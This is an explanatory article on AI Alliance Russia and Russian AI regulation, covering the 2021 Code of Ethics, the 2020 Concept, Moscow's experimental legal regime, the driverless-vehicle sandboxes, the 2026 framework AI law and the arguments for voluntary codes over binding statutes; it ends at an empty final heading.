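# AI Alliance Russia on AI regulation: voluntary codes, legal experiments and binding law

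## The AI Alliance and the kinds of rules at issue

AI Alliance Russia is an association of large Russian companies that promotes the use of artificial intelligence across the Russian economy and represents business when the state makes rules about AI. Its leading members include the state-controlled bank Sberbank, also called Sber, and the internet company Yandex. The association is separate from the international AI Alliance that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. The Russian Alliance wrote a voluntary Code of Ethics in AI, which companies began to sign in October 2021. In *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026), the Alliance claimed a key role in drafting the country's new AI statute.

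It is harder to say what kind of binding AI law the Alliance wants than whether it wants any. Besides forbidding things, a statute can define terms, lift restrictions or direct public money to an industry, and a company that opposes bans may lobby hard for a law of this kind. Much also depends on who is speaking, since the people who represent the Alliance on regulation hold senior jobs at its largest member.

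### Founding, members and purpose

Sberbank chief executive Herman Gref announced the Alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, the bank's annual AI conference. TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* lists the six founders: Sberbank, Yandex, the oil company Gazprom Neft, the mobile operator MTS, the internet group Mail.ru (VK since 2021) and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a sovereign wealth fund. The business news service EWDN reports that they signed the founding agreement the next day, a few weeks after President Vladimir Putin enacted a national AI strategy running to 2030. TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance* notes that Gazprom Neft was the only industrial company among them.

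The state was involved in the project from the start. Gref described it as a public-private partnership, with a deputy prime minister as its partner in government and the Ministry of Economic Development in charge of the subject. Legally, though, the Alliance is an association, which in Russian civil law means a non-profit body that members join voluntarily to pursue common interests. Kirill Bulatov, its head in 2020, told TASS in an interview available on the Alliance's website that it took no state money and was funded by its member companies. The two descriptions can both be true, but the lack of state money is less significant than it seems because the contributors include a state-controlled bank and a sovereign fund.

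People also move between the two sides. In March 2025 the supervisory board appointed Valeria Vorobyova to run the Alliance. She came from the Ministry of Economic Development, where she had headed the department for strategic development and innovation and overseen work on the national AI strategy. A Russian government document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows a similar mixture. The document credits business with forming the Alliance and, in the same passage, assigns the ministry to coordinate a national AI roadmap that includes measures by Sberbank and RDIF.

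Membership has since spread well beyond technology. By February 2024, when the Moscow technical university Skoltech (2024) reported on the Alliance's new Science Council, the members also included the housebuilder Samolet, the fertiliser maker Uralchem, the farming group Rusagro, the petrochemicals company Sibur and the steelmaker Severstal. AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026) adds T-Technologies, which owns T-Bank, and confirms that Yandex is still a member. A complete current list is hard to find because the home page shows participants as logos and ends the row with "and others". In 2019 Gref invited companies of every size to join, but all the members named here are large.

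Some companies work with the Alliance through its six industry clubs, which cover finance, agribusiness, transport and logistics, telecommunications and IT, healthcare, and construction. The operator Rostelecom chaired the telecommunications club's first meeting on 22 April 2026, and its competitors VimpelCom, MTS, Megafon and T2 attended. The club aims to agree on a single position for the sector on the use of AI, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance and ICT Companies Join Forces to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026), and its plans include standards for data centres and "aligning the industry with government policy". Attending a club does not by itself make a company a member of the Alliance, so a club's position may differ from the Alliance's.

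The Alliance's stated mission is to be the centre of AI development in Russia and to secure technological leadership for the country and for its own corporate members. The mission statement doesn't mention regulation, but in a 2020 interview Bulatov listed helping to draft regulatory documents among the Alliance's tasks, alongside education and the training of specialists. He said the founders had come together because they realised that their progress depended partly on "how quickly laws are passed to help launch products". The companies were therefore asking for legislation from the beginning, specifically laws that would let products onto the market.

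### Who speaks for the Alliance

Two men make most of the Alliance's statements on regulation. Alexander Vedyakhin chairs the Alliance's supervisory board and is first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. Andrey Neznamov, a lawyer, led the Alliance's working group on "Normative Regulation" while he was managing director of Sberbank's AI Regulation Center, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*. He later moved to the bank's Center for Human-Centered AI. He also chairs the commission that oversees the Code of Ethics, and the Code's signatories re-elected him as chair in July 2024, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024).

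In 2025 Neznamov was also secretary general of the AI Alliance Network. Despite the similar name, it is a separate organisation, and its statements are not the Russian Alliance's. Vedyakhin described it in Khaleej Times' *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (2025) as a grouping of 17 industry associations from 14 countries. UNIDO's *AI Alliance Network*, an entry in a United Nations directory, describes it as an informal voluntary network.

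With so many posts in so few hands, it is easy to credit the Alliance with views it never adopted. Four sorts of statement need keeping apart:

- The Alliance speaks as a body when it issues a document or publishes a statement in its own name. The Code is one example, and the July 2026 claim about drafting the AI bill is another.
- An officer speaks for the Alliance when he invokes his post there or describes its position. This is good evidence of what the leadership thinks and weaker evidence of what the members have agreed.
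- A member company speaks for itself, even when the company is Sberbank.
- Sberbank employees who write as scholars speak for themselves. Neznamov's academic work on AI law may explain the thinking behind an Alliance document, but the Alliance did not issue it.

In November 2026 Kirill Tsarev, another first deputy chairman at Sberbank, argued that the market must create a trusted environment for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and decide the rules they work under. His speech, reported by Петрова (2026) in *Сбер*, counts as a member company's opinion. The headline of AI Alliance Russia's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026) quotes Vedyakhin as saying "In the AI Alliance, we talk about 'controlled autonomy'". That remark counts as an Alliance officer's because he invokes the Alliance and the Alliance published his words, even though its summary of the interview gives only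 his Sberbank title.

It is less clear whether Sberbank or the Alliance was represented at a meeting with the Russian Orthodox Church on 28 November 2026. Радонеж's *Представители Сбербанка и Синодальной комиссии по биоэтике и высоким технологиям обсудили моральные* (2026), a notice on an Orthodox news site, lists Neznamov in the bank's delegation and gives both his bank post and his chairmanship of the Code's commission. Vedyakhin, who led the Sberbank side, promised what "the bank" would do, so the promise is Sberbank's. Where a statement could belong to either the bank or the Alliance, it is safer to attribute it to the bank.

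### Kinds of rule

It helps to ask two things about any rule: who wrote it, and what can happen to a company that ignores it.

A *binding statute* is an act of parliament. In Russia the State Duma adopts a federal law, the Federation Council approves it and the president signs it. Courts and agencies then apply it, whether or not the companies concerned agreed to it.

A *framework law* is as binding as any other statute, but it sets definitions and principles and leaves detailed duties to later acts. The AI law in force since 1 September 2026 is a framework law. *Григоренко сообщил детали нового закона "О поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (Миронов, 2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko called it a framework that introduces no bans. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Denuo, describes it as mainly an incentive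 for developers. A company's support for a framework law is therefore weak evidence that it would accept strict duties.

Those duties, if they come, will probably be set out in *government by-laws*, which the government or a ministry issues under powers that a statute grants. By-laws bind companies just as the statute does, but parliament does not vote on each one and officials can change them faster. In an interview, Senator Artem Sheikin, whose section of a Federation Council advisory body had discussed AI rules for five years, said that lawmakers took up some of its proposals and left others for a later date or for government acts (Кондратьева, 2026, *Сенатор Шейкин рассказал, какой вклад СФ внес в закон о регулировании ИИ*). For a business association, lobbying therefore continues after the president signs the law.

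A *technical standard* sets out requirements or methods of measurement for a product or process. Russian law makes standards voluntary in principle, though a statute, a by-law or a contract can make one compulsory by referring to it. The Alliance already works in this area. At the end of 2023 it announced plans for a library of reference metrics for machine-learning models (AI Alliance Russia, *AI Alliance has announced its intentions to focus on the development*). In November 2025 eleven companies, most of them in finance, signed a memorandum recognising a common method for calculating how much they earn or save by using AI. The Alliance calls the method a standard for the whole financial industry, but it measures profit, and asking companies to accept a safety standard would be very different.

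*Soft law* means written norms that guide conduct but that no court or regulator enforces. *Self-regulation* means rules that an industry writes and oversees itself. The two differ in Russian practice, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The central bank's code of ethics for AI in finance is soft law but not self-regulation, because a regulator wrote it. In a statement by the Bank of Russia, one of its department heads, Stanislav Korop, described "soft regulation" as the most suitable option for the Russian market at the current stage. Self-regulation can also be binding. Russian auditors, for example, must belong to a self-regulatory organisation and lose the right to practise if they are expelled. The code for AI in medical insurance that Sber's insurance company proposed in November 2026 fits both terms. According to Открытые системы's *В «Сбере» предложили ввести кодекс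 ИИ для медстрахования* (2026), the company wants to agree the text with the whole industry, including a guarantee that AI will not lead to unjustified refusals.

The *experimental legal regime*, Russia's version of a regulatory sandbox, exempts named participants from certain legal rules for a set time and purpose. Only a statute can authorise anyone to set another statute aside, so a company that asks for a sandbox is asking for binding law that loosens other law. Moscow's AI experiment rests on Federal Law 123-FZ, and the general procedure on Federal Law 258-FZ. Under the general procedure, as the Alliance summarised it in September 2020, each company designs its own project and then needs approval from government agencies and market participants.

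### A voluntary code with official backing

State support for the Code of Ethics raises the question of whether it is still self-regulation. The Alliance calls the code nonbinding and voluntary, limits it to civil uses of AI and describes it as a "format of self-regulation". But when it announced the signing, the Alliance said that the Presidential Administration, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development had supported the drafting. Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff to the president, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko attended the ceremony.

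The Code is still soft law, because Parliament did not adopt it, no ministry issued it under a legal power, and a firm that refuses to sign breaks no law. It is also partly self-regulation, with state sponsorship. Industry supplied the text and much of the oversight. Neznamov chairs the commission, and Yandex and MTS have had seats on it beside universities and the Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed innovation body. One of the commission's working groups is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply. The president's staff also helped with the draft, and the Code addresses the government as well as developers.

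Official encouragement to sign a voluntary code can amount to pressure when it comes from someone who hands out licences or contracts. The evidence for such pressure here is thin. RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported that Chernyshenko quoted the Code in a lecture at a youth festival in September 2026, but that is publicity. The number of signatories grew from about 30 in November 2021 to more than 900 by the time AI Alliance Russia published *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025), but the total does not show how many firms were persuaded and how many thought it unwise to stay out. Pressure is a stronger concern with the central bank's code. Large banks, including VTB, were signing up to it in August 2026, according to NewsProm.Ru's *Банки присоединяются к Кодексу нейросетевой этики ЦБ* (2026). The code is only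 a recommendation, but the central bank also supervises those banks and can withdraw their licences.

A voluntary code would no longer be only soft law if another rule attached legal consequences to signing it. For example, if a ministry made signing a condition for a subsidy, a state contract or entry to a sandbox, the code would gain force through that rule, even though its text still described it as voluntary. Official encouragement without such consequences makes a code more influential, but the code remains soft law.

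### Main documents, 2019 to 2026

For 2026, the date of the government's bill comes from Ведомости, *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). The dates of its passage and signature come from Кузнецов, *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России* (2026).

- October 2019: President Putin enacts the National Strategy for the Development of AI until 2030.
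- 9 November 2019: Six companies sign the agreement founding the Alliance.
- 24 April 2020: Federal Law 123-FZ establishes Moscow's experimental legal regime for AI.
- 31 July 2020: Federal Law 258-FZ creates a general procedure for experimental legal regimes.
- 19 August 2020: The government approves the 2020 Concept for regulating AI and robotics.
- 26 October 2021: The Alliance's members and other organisations sign the Code of Ethics.
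- 15 February 2024: A presidential decree updates the National Strategy.
- 12 December 2024: The Code's commission presents a white paper on AI ethics.
- 25 June 2026: The government sends its AI bill to the State Duma.
- 8 July 2026: The State Duma adopts the bill.
- 17 July 2026: The Federation Council approves it.
- 26 July 2026: President Putin signs the 2026 AI Act.
- 1 September 2026: The act enters into force.

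## The 2020 Concept and Moscow's legal experiment

The Russian government set its general approach to AI regulation on 19 August 2020, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved the Concept. This was more than a year before companies began signing the Code of Ethics. Mishustin spoke of removing barriers "in various spheres, from medicine to space", as quoted in ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020). The Concept imposes no duties on companies. The order approving it directed federal ministries to follow it when making policy and gave them three months to propose ways to implement it. Parliament had already passed two laws allowing legal experiments, one for Moscow and one for the whole country.

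### The terms of the Concept

The 2020 Concept's priority aim for the years to 2024 is to stimulate the development and use of trusted and safe AI and robotics. It tasks lawmakers with creating a legal basis that mainly encourages these technologies, identifying laws that hinder developers and building a national system of standards. The rules must also protect citizens' rights to the "necessary degree". Mishustin's government left the most disputed questions for further discussion.

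The Concept contains two different tests for new restrictions. Its list of principles allows them where a technology carries an objectively high risk of harm to the people involved, to human rights or to the interests of society and the state. A later, narrower passage rules out regulatory limits on AI except where there is a high risk to citizens' life and health, and separately forbids uses that clearly threaten defence or state security. A lending system that discriminates against some applicants violates their rights without endangering anyone's life, so officials could restrict it under the broader test but probably not under the narrower one. Under either test, they must weigh the size and likelihood of the harm against the expected benefit, and they cannot restrict a product merely because it uses AI.

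The chapters on particular fields are equally cautious. The Concept acknowledges that consumers cannot always understand or predict how AI products behave, but it advises against any additional restrictions on these products before 2024. In finance, it would allow new restrictions only after an assessment of their effects, which may include a sandbox trial. The Concept reserves compulsory certification for exceptional cases and rules it out until the relevant standards exist. It finds no need for radical change to liability rules but calls for further work on no-fault liability, compensation funds and compulsory insurance.

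The Concept calls for support for self-regulation, including codes of ethics. It also encourages developers to adopt ethical norms on handling data and describing their products honestly, with voluntary certification against those norms. Government policy had therefore already requested such a code when the Alliance produced its own in 2021.

But the government didn't expect codes to replace legislation. In TASS's *Top economic official says global expertise to aid in AI rollout*, Deputy Economy Minister Oksana Tarasenko said her ministry was preparing a schedule of about 80 legal acts. Asked whether a lack of regulation gave developers more freedom, she said it did not and cited outdated rules on personal data as an example. The Alliance's founders had made a similar point about laws that help to launch products.

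### Who drafted it

The Concept names no authors. ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020), a notice credited to Sberbank, calls Neznamov a co-author of both the Concept and the national AI strategy. He was then an executive director at the bank. Sberbank also had higher-level access, since Gref co-chaired a government AI subcommittee with the economy minister, according to CSET's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*.

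This is fairly good evidence that Neznamov, an employee of a leading Alliance member, helped write the Concept, although it comes from his employer. No available source shows that the Alliance took part as a body, or which passages he wrote. The Concept makes industry involvement official policy. It calls for developers to help prepare legal acts on AI and lists business associations among those who should carry it out.

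### The hybrid approach

At a government strategy session chaired by Mishustin in September 2023, officials described Russia's approach as hybrid. The fullest defence of this approach is *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025) by Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, all Sberbank employees. They observe that many countries are wary of a single law for all uses of AI and prefer rules that they can adapt. They argue that Russia can balance innovation against the public interest by combining statutes on particular problems with ethical codes and technical standards. In an interview for ICT.Moscow's *Results of 2020* (2020), Neznamov had said that standards cover technical details that would be impractical to write into a statute. He also called attempts to impose one general template on AI internationally a "dead-end road" that could destroy the industry.

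The statutory part of the hybrid includes some real duties. Since 2023, for example, online services that recommend content have had to disclose that they do so and publish information about how their recommendation systems work. The technical part includes 131 standards planned under a programme running to 2024. The ethical part is the Alliance's Code.

The word "horizontal" is confusing here because Neznamov has used it in three senses. He and his two co-authors apply it to Russia's sector-by-sector model, though most lawyers use it for general laws such as the EU's AI Act. They also use it in that ordinary sense when they describe the world's caution about "universal horizontal legislation". In 2020 Neznamov had called the Moscow experiment "horizontal" because it covered a territory and the national sandbox law "vertical" because it covered particular fields. "Sector-by-sector" is a clearer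 name for the model that he and his co-authors defend.

Neznamov and colleagues estimate that the authorities had carried out more than half of the Concept's provisions by late 2024. They don't explain how they counted, and one of them reportedly helped to write the Concept. Their first example, the national sandbox law (Law 258-FZ), is a poor one because the State Duma adopted it on 22 July 2020, four weeks before the government approved the Concept. Later measures, such as the 2024 law on anonymised data, fit the claim better.

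They also cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This could mean the hybrid approach was working. It also weakens the case for removing more rules, because most developers in 2023 did not see regulation as a major obstacle.

### Moscow's experiment under Law 123-FZ

Federal Law 123-FZ of 24 April 2020 set up a five-year experiment in Moscow, starting on 1 July. According to Lidings' *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow*, its main purpose was to examine how AI works and which parts of the economy need it, so that lawmakers could decide whether to amend the general law.

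Companies and individual entrepreneurs could join if they were registered in Moscow and the city entered them in a public register of participants. Clifford Chance's *Moscow acts as test bed for Russian AI regulation* (2020) lists the technologies covered, including computer vision, speech recognition and automated decision-making. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the city government supervised the experiment and could write detailed rules, which bound only the registered participants. The design included a coordination council, but the city approved the council's regulations only on 3 December 2020, five months after the experiment began, in a decree cited by *Experimental Legal Regime in Order to Create the Necessary Conditions*.

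The main concession to business concerned personal data. Law 123-FZ amended two articles of the Law on Personal Data, and Neznamov and colleagues cite those articles as the basis for processing anonymised data without the person's consent. The change also covered anonymised health data. Participants had to sign a data-processing agreement with the city before receiving any data. Only participants could receive the data, and it had to stay in Moscow, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Experimental AI regime to be introduced in Moscow*.

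Gowling WLG's *Future AI regulation in Russia* objected that the law did not settle how data would be erased, how the city would protect privacy or who would be liable if anonymisation failed. Keeping the data in Moscow limits where they can go but does not resolve these issues. The gap on liability was serious because Russian law in 2020 had no separate category for data that nobody could link back to a person. Neznamov told ICT.Moscow that businesses wanted such a category, but the drafters had dropped it from a bill that reached the State Duma that July.

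For example, a Moscow company that wants to predict crowding at clinics would apply to join the register. Once admitted, it would sign an agreement with the city, which would supply anonymised visit records. The company would train its model on the records, keep them in Moscow and share them with nobody outside the experiment. If the product proved useful, the city could use it more widely.

There seems to be no published account of a real participant going through all these steps. ICT.Moscow's *Moscow's Special Project for Interaction with AI Developers* describes a web page where the city invited proposals and offered sample datasets on cultural events, courtyards, waste-container sites and roads. Such data could be useful, but a developer would hardly need an exemption from privacy law to work with them.

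The best-documented company case comes from a separate Moscow healthcare experiment that began in February 2020, before Law 123-FZ existed. Anna Meshcheryakova, chief executive of the medical AI company Third Opinion, told ICT.Moscow that participants could use services that official treatment standards did not yet mention. They also did not need to register their software as a medical device. This was a substantial advantage because regulators placed AI systems in the most dangerous class of medical software and had registered only three such products by the end of 2020.

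Law 233-FZ of 8 August 2024 changed how data reach developers. Nationally, the Ministry of Digital Development can now require companies to anonymise personal data at their own expense and upload them to a state information system. Users can work with the resulting datasets only inside that system. The Moscow government gained a similar right to assemble regional datasets. Moscow companies may send the regional system voice recordings and, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service, images of people's faces. It is hard to see how a recognisable face can be anonymous in the ordinary sense of the word. The amended Moscow law allows companies to transfer both the recordings and the images without the person's consent (Olifirenko, 2025).

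This law has mixed effects for large Alliance members. It gives developers a legal route to more data, which businesses had asked for, but also requires companies that hold a lot of data to supply it to the state.

The experiment's original five-year term ended on 30 June 2025. Public sources do not make clear whether it closed then or continues under an extension. Neznamov and colleagues, who were still checking their references in July 2025, describe it in the present tense and mention no closing date. Parliament gave Moscow new data powers less than a year before the term was due to end, which suggests that it expected at least that part of the experiment to continue.

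### The national sandboxes

Law 258-FZ, unlike the Moscow law, gives each project a separate regime with its own territory and exemptions. By mid-2025 there were 16 such regimes, 13 of which involved driverless vehicles, according to *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025). Some exemptions remove safeguards as well as paperwork. For example, a 2021 law lifts certain ethics committee and expert council requirements for AI-assisted healthcare.

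Yandex's driverless cars show how a member company's request can become an exemption. In 2020 the Alliance founders Yandex, Sberbank and Gazprom Neft belonged, with the truck maker KAMAZ, to an informal group that sent the government proposals on testing such vehicles. At the end of that year Yandex said it was ready to run cars without a safety driver in a small town, but that Russia had no legal mechanism for this. In March 2022 the government created a regime that let the company Yandex Tests run cars with a test driver on board at set locations in Moscow, in the technology town of Innopolis and in the Sirius federal territory. Cars with nobody inside could run only in Innopolis and at the Skolkovo innovation centre, under the control of a remote operator.

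Sberbank's group used the same route. A letter from the Ministry of Economic Development (Минэкономразвития России) records a proposal by Sber Automotive Technologies and other applicants to carry passengers and freight in driverless vehicles in several regions. In December 2022 the government approved a regime matching this description.

Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 amended the national sandbox law, not the Moscow one, to add protections for people outside the participating companies. Every participant must now insure its liability for harm to people's life, health or property, and for damage to organisations' property. When AI causes harm in a sandbox, a commission must investigate and issue an opinion on who was responsible. The economy ministry set the commission's procedure that November. These protections arrived more than two years after Yandex's regime began.

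### What the experiments prove for the Alliance's case

Sandboxes are quite good support for the Alliance's call for laws that help launch products. The Yandex regime, for example, allowed tests that ordinary road rules had blocked. If the tests prove safe, they are a good reason to change those rules permanently.

Legal experiments are much weaker evidence for self-regulation, because a sandbox is binding law, even when the companies that benefit are Alliance members. The government decided where Yandex's empty cars could drive, and it can change the conditions. A good safety record under those conditions might be due to the remote operators and the limited routes, and would be little evidence of how companies behave when they have only promised to follow a code. The choice of companies also matters, because a firm that can design a legal experiment and win approval for it may be more careful,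 or just richer, than the average developer.

Experience in the sandboxes has so far led to both more freedom and more binding conditions. Business Magazine's *Pilot Project for Using Unmanned Trucks on Public Roads Extended Until 2028* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the government extended the driverless-truck regime until 2028 and allowed trucks to run with nobody in the cab from 2026, but also added new requirements. This fits an argument for testing first and legislating afterwards, which Buryaga and colleagues at Moscow's Higher School of Economics also favour. Legislation has been slow. The Concept called for rules that would move automated vehicles from experiments to permanent use, yet in mid-2025 a federal law on them was still a draft.

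Published evaluations do not settle whether the experiments worked. An official in Moscow's IT department expected the first results of the city's experiment in 2021. In *Experimental Legal Framework of Artificial Intelligence in Russia (the Example of Moscow)*, an analysis of legal texts, Belikova considers the changes to personal-data rules a natural result of the move to a data economy, but she finds shortcomings in the regulation and thinks that citizens' concerns and prejudices cancel out much of AI's benefit. Neither the Sberbank paper nor the one by Buryaga and colleagues gives accident rates, numbers of products launched or cases of failed anonymisation. The number of sandboxes is evidence that the government is willing to grant exemptions, but without such figures it is hard to tell whether those exemptions are safe.

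## The argument for voluntary codes and the objections to it

A sandbox is binding law, so the Alliance's case for self-regulation must rest on its Code of Ethics. Supporters of voluntary codes usually combine some of four claims: technology changes faster than statutes, early restrictions would slow a small market, codes lead the public to trust AI, and norms that work in practice can become law later. Several people who make these claims have no post at the Alliance. The claims could also support almost any code, so it helps to know first what this one can make a company do.

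### How the Code works

From the start, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* has covered only civil AI, and only matters that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not yet govern. Once parliament legislates on a subject, the Code no longer covers it.

To apply to join the Code, an organisation only has to email a signed form to the Alliance, which runs the secretariat of the Code's Commission. The Commission considers the application and keeps a public register of signatories. Customers, data suppliers, universities, state bodies and foreign organisations can join, as well as developers. Each signatory agrees to follow the Code's recommendations and should, if possible, name an AI ethics officer within two months.

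Many of those recommendations are mild. The Code says companies should verify that their algorithms and data do not "intentionally discriminate", but it only encourages them to develop ways of finding and preventing other bias. Yet the Alliance's own brochure about the Code includes the case of a recruiting tool that favoured men because of patterns in past hiring data, a bias that nobody need have intended. The Code is firmer on "strong" AI, meaning universal systems. It says their use should be under state control, so even the Alliance's voluntary document does not leave everything to companies.

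Under its 2022 regulations, the Commission is responsible for monitoring how well signatories carry out the Code, exchanging experience and drafting proposals on new problems. It has published recommendations on topics such as the transparency of algorithms and the choices a driverless car might face in an accident. Anyone can report an unethical use of AI through the Code's website, and the Commission promises to reply.

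The Code contains no penalties for signatories that break it, such as fines or a procedure for expulsion. Companies may compile a public collection of best "and/or worst" practices, which could embarrass an offender, but the collection is optional. If the conduct also breaks a law, the usual legal penalties apply, whether or not the company has signed. The website lists dozens of past events, including many signing ceremonies and an awards gala, but none of the headlines concerns a breach.

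Signing may still bring advantages. Under the Code, joining and following it "may be taken into account" when organisations grant support measures or deal with one another. It is unclear whether any ministry has used this clause to favour signatories.

In April 2026 the website showed 1,294 signatories, 423 of which had joined at a single technology congress. A list that the Alliance published in October 2025 ends at number 453, although the Alliance had already announced more than 900 signatories. The list may leave out the mass signing. It includes Sber, Yandex, Gazprom and Russian Railways, but also the Volgograd planetarium and the Volgograd regional puppet theatre, whose signatures are not evidence of how AI developers behave.

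### Do statutes come too late?

On the day companies first signed the Code, Anna Serebryanikova, president of the Big Data Association, told TASS that regulation lags behind technology for objective reasons and should do so. She argued that ethical norms are hard to turn into rigid rules because applying them takes judgment and some agreement in society. Serebryanikova was speaking for her own association, not for the Alliance. In an article on the principles of AI development, Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, similarly concludes that it is premature to write even general principles into law while the technology is growing so quickly.

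The Alliance's own version was more cautious. According to AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021), Neznamov, speaking as head of its working group on regulation, told a Federation Council round table in September 2021 that common approaches to AI and their "harmonious introduction into the legal field" were becoming more relevant. He added that ethical recommendations could be very important for the development of the technology. He was arguing for a code, but not against having a statute as well.

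Alexander Khinshtein, who then chaired the State Duma's Information Policy Committee, thought the lag was a reason to legislate. In April 2024 he called the ethical declarations that business had accepted "very good" but said there obviously needed to be a law. He complained that AI appeared in only two Russian laws, and only as references. Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) reports that he wanted AI kept within defined boundaries and under human control. He also accepted part of the industry's case, warning that lawmakers must not "arrest technical progress". Work on the legislation had not started, and he expected to discuss it as part of a wider Digital Code.

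Neznamov and colleagues at Sberbank come closest to a reply from the Alliance's side in their defence of the hybrid approach. They list binding rules on medical software, recommendation services and access to data, and treat the Code as one non-binding part of that approach. This fairly answers the claim that Russia left AI entirely to voluntary codes, but not Khinshtein, who wanted a general law covering the whole field.

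The lag is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker reason to avoid statutes altogether, because lawmakers can set the principles in statute and leave the detail to by-laws. Kharitonova would object that the principles are unsettled too. But some of the Code's principles don't depend on the state of the technology, such as the principle that a person or a company, never the AI system, must answer for the consequences of the system's decisions. The Alliance wrote that down for the whole country in 2021, and parliament could probably have done the same.

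### Would early rules slow a small market?

Alexander Vedyakhin made this argument in December 2024 by comparing Russia with its competitors. He told Reuters that the EU and China were putting too many obstacles in the way of AI developers and that Russia would take a different approach. Brussels Signal's *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says* (2024) identifies him only as deputy head of Sberbank, so the remark counts as the bank's rather than the Alliance's.

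The Alliance reported much the same view in a news notice about a July 2024 meeting of the Code's signatories. According to the notice, speakers stressed that soft regulation or self-regulation lets the Russian industry develop rapidly, especially compared with strictly regulated countries. The notice does not name the speakers or give growth figures.

Two bankers, neither speaking for the Alliance, went further in May 2026, while a government bill on AI was under discussion. Andrey Kostin, the head of VTB, warned against "extreme restrictions" and said that Russia lagged far behind the United States and China. Vladimir Verkhoshinsky, chief executive of Alfa Bank, saw no need to regulate AI at this stage and called regulation impossible, Interfax (2026) reported.

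Vedyakhin's and Kostin's remarks are hard to reconcile. If China regulates AI more strictly than Russia and is still far ahead, the strictness of regulation can't be the main factor in who leads. A defender of light rules could answer that China has more money, engineers and customers, and would be further ahead without its restrictions. That may be true, but then light rules will do little for Russia unless it can close those other gaps.

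The official surveys that Neznamov and colleagues cite are a more direct test. The share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. The National AI Development Center, a government body, ran the 2023 survey with the state pollster VCIOM. The 2021 survey appears to be a study by the research centre Platforma and the government's Analytical Center. The 35% figure is hard to trace because Neznamov and colleagues cite a 2024 index of how ready various industries are for AI as the source for the 2021 survey.

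Platforma's method affects how far the surveys can be relied on. Researchers questioned 2,500 AI specialists and held 50 longer interviews, half of them with people from business. They recruited the specialists through targeted online advertising, staff mailing lists at organisations that make AI products, and professional communities, including Telegram channels, then screened the volunteers to check that they fitted the target group. About two thirds of the sample worked for a company and only 8% ran their own business. An employed programmer may never deal with a regulator, even if the company's lawyers spend much of their time meeting its demands. The government also had an interest in the result, because one of its AI targets was to raise specialists' satisfaction with working conditions.

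Despite these weaknesses, the figures suggest that regulation was not the main thing slowing Russian AI. Even in 2021, almost two thirds of developers did not see it as a major obstacle. Neznamov and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with warnings from Sberbank's own management about the danger of too many rules.

The fall to 22% is harder to interpret. Between the two surveys, sanctions cut Russia off from many advanced chips and many specialists left the country, so regulation may have begun to look like a minor problem by comparison. Supporters of soft rules can also point out that Russia had no strict general AI law in either year, so the low figure could be a result of light regulation. The surveys count against the claim that existing rules held developers back much, but they cannot show how developers would react to stricter rules like the EU's AI Act.

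Nor could a voluntary code have removed any obstacles that came from laws on personal data or medical devices.

### Do codes build trust?

The Alliance made this claim most plainly in its September 2021 statement, which says the Code is meant to "solve the problem of distrust" of AI among users, society and the state. The brochure adds that signing can strengthen a company's reputation as a reliable developer and increase customers' confidence in its products.

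The argument for voluntary codes has some merit. According to Kommersant (2021), only three Russian companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, had rules of this kind before the national Code. A company with no ethics policy now has a text to start from, a named officer and other signatories to consult. The Alliance presented a separate code for medicine and healthcare in April 2025, so the general principles have also led to rules for a particular field.

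Serebryanikova supports self-regulation, and her association's code on the use of data had attracted 40 companies in almost two years. But she said that signing codes would hardly improve people's lives unless companies and the government changed how they worked.

A label also builds trust only if it helps customers tell careful companies from careless ones. Customers cannot learn much from a register that organisations join by sending in a form and that has no procedure for removing them. The register would be much more useful if the Commission's working group on compliance published its assessments of each company. The Code also permits voluntary certification, which could give customers better evidence, but companies can sign the Code without it. The Alliance does not appear to have published any measurement of whether the Code has changed public trust.

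### Can tested norms become law?

On this view, a code is a trial stage before legislation. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova told the Federation Council round table in 2021 that the Code did not fully resolve the problem and that its basic principles should develop into legal norms and practice. The Alliance published her remarks on its website, but she was speaking as a legislator. Serebryanikova also called self-regulation an important stage before government regulation.

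Research on Russian companies gives the idea some support. *Governing AI through interaction* (2024), a study based on fifty interviews, describes how plans for applying ethical principles run into unforeseen events. Staff improvise a response, the response becomes routine, and the routine changes how the company understands the original principle. Norms developed this way are probably more workable than norms a drafter invents at a desk. But they start as habits inside companies, so for lawmakers to use them, someone has to collect them, check whether they protect the public, and report the failures as well as the successes.

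The Code makes no provision for that last step. It has no trial period, no criteria for success and no date by which a recommendation should either become law or lapse. A company that prefers voluntary rules can therefore always say that it is too early for binding ones. Verkhoshinsky was still saying so in May 2026, four and a half years after the first companies signed. A code could be a useful way to test rules before they become law, but only if someone other than the signatories decides when the test ends.

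### Regulatory gifting

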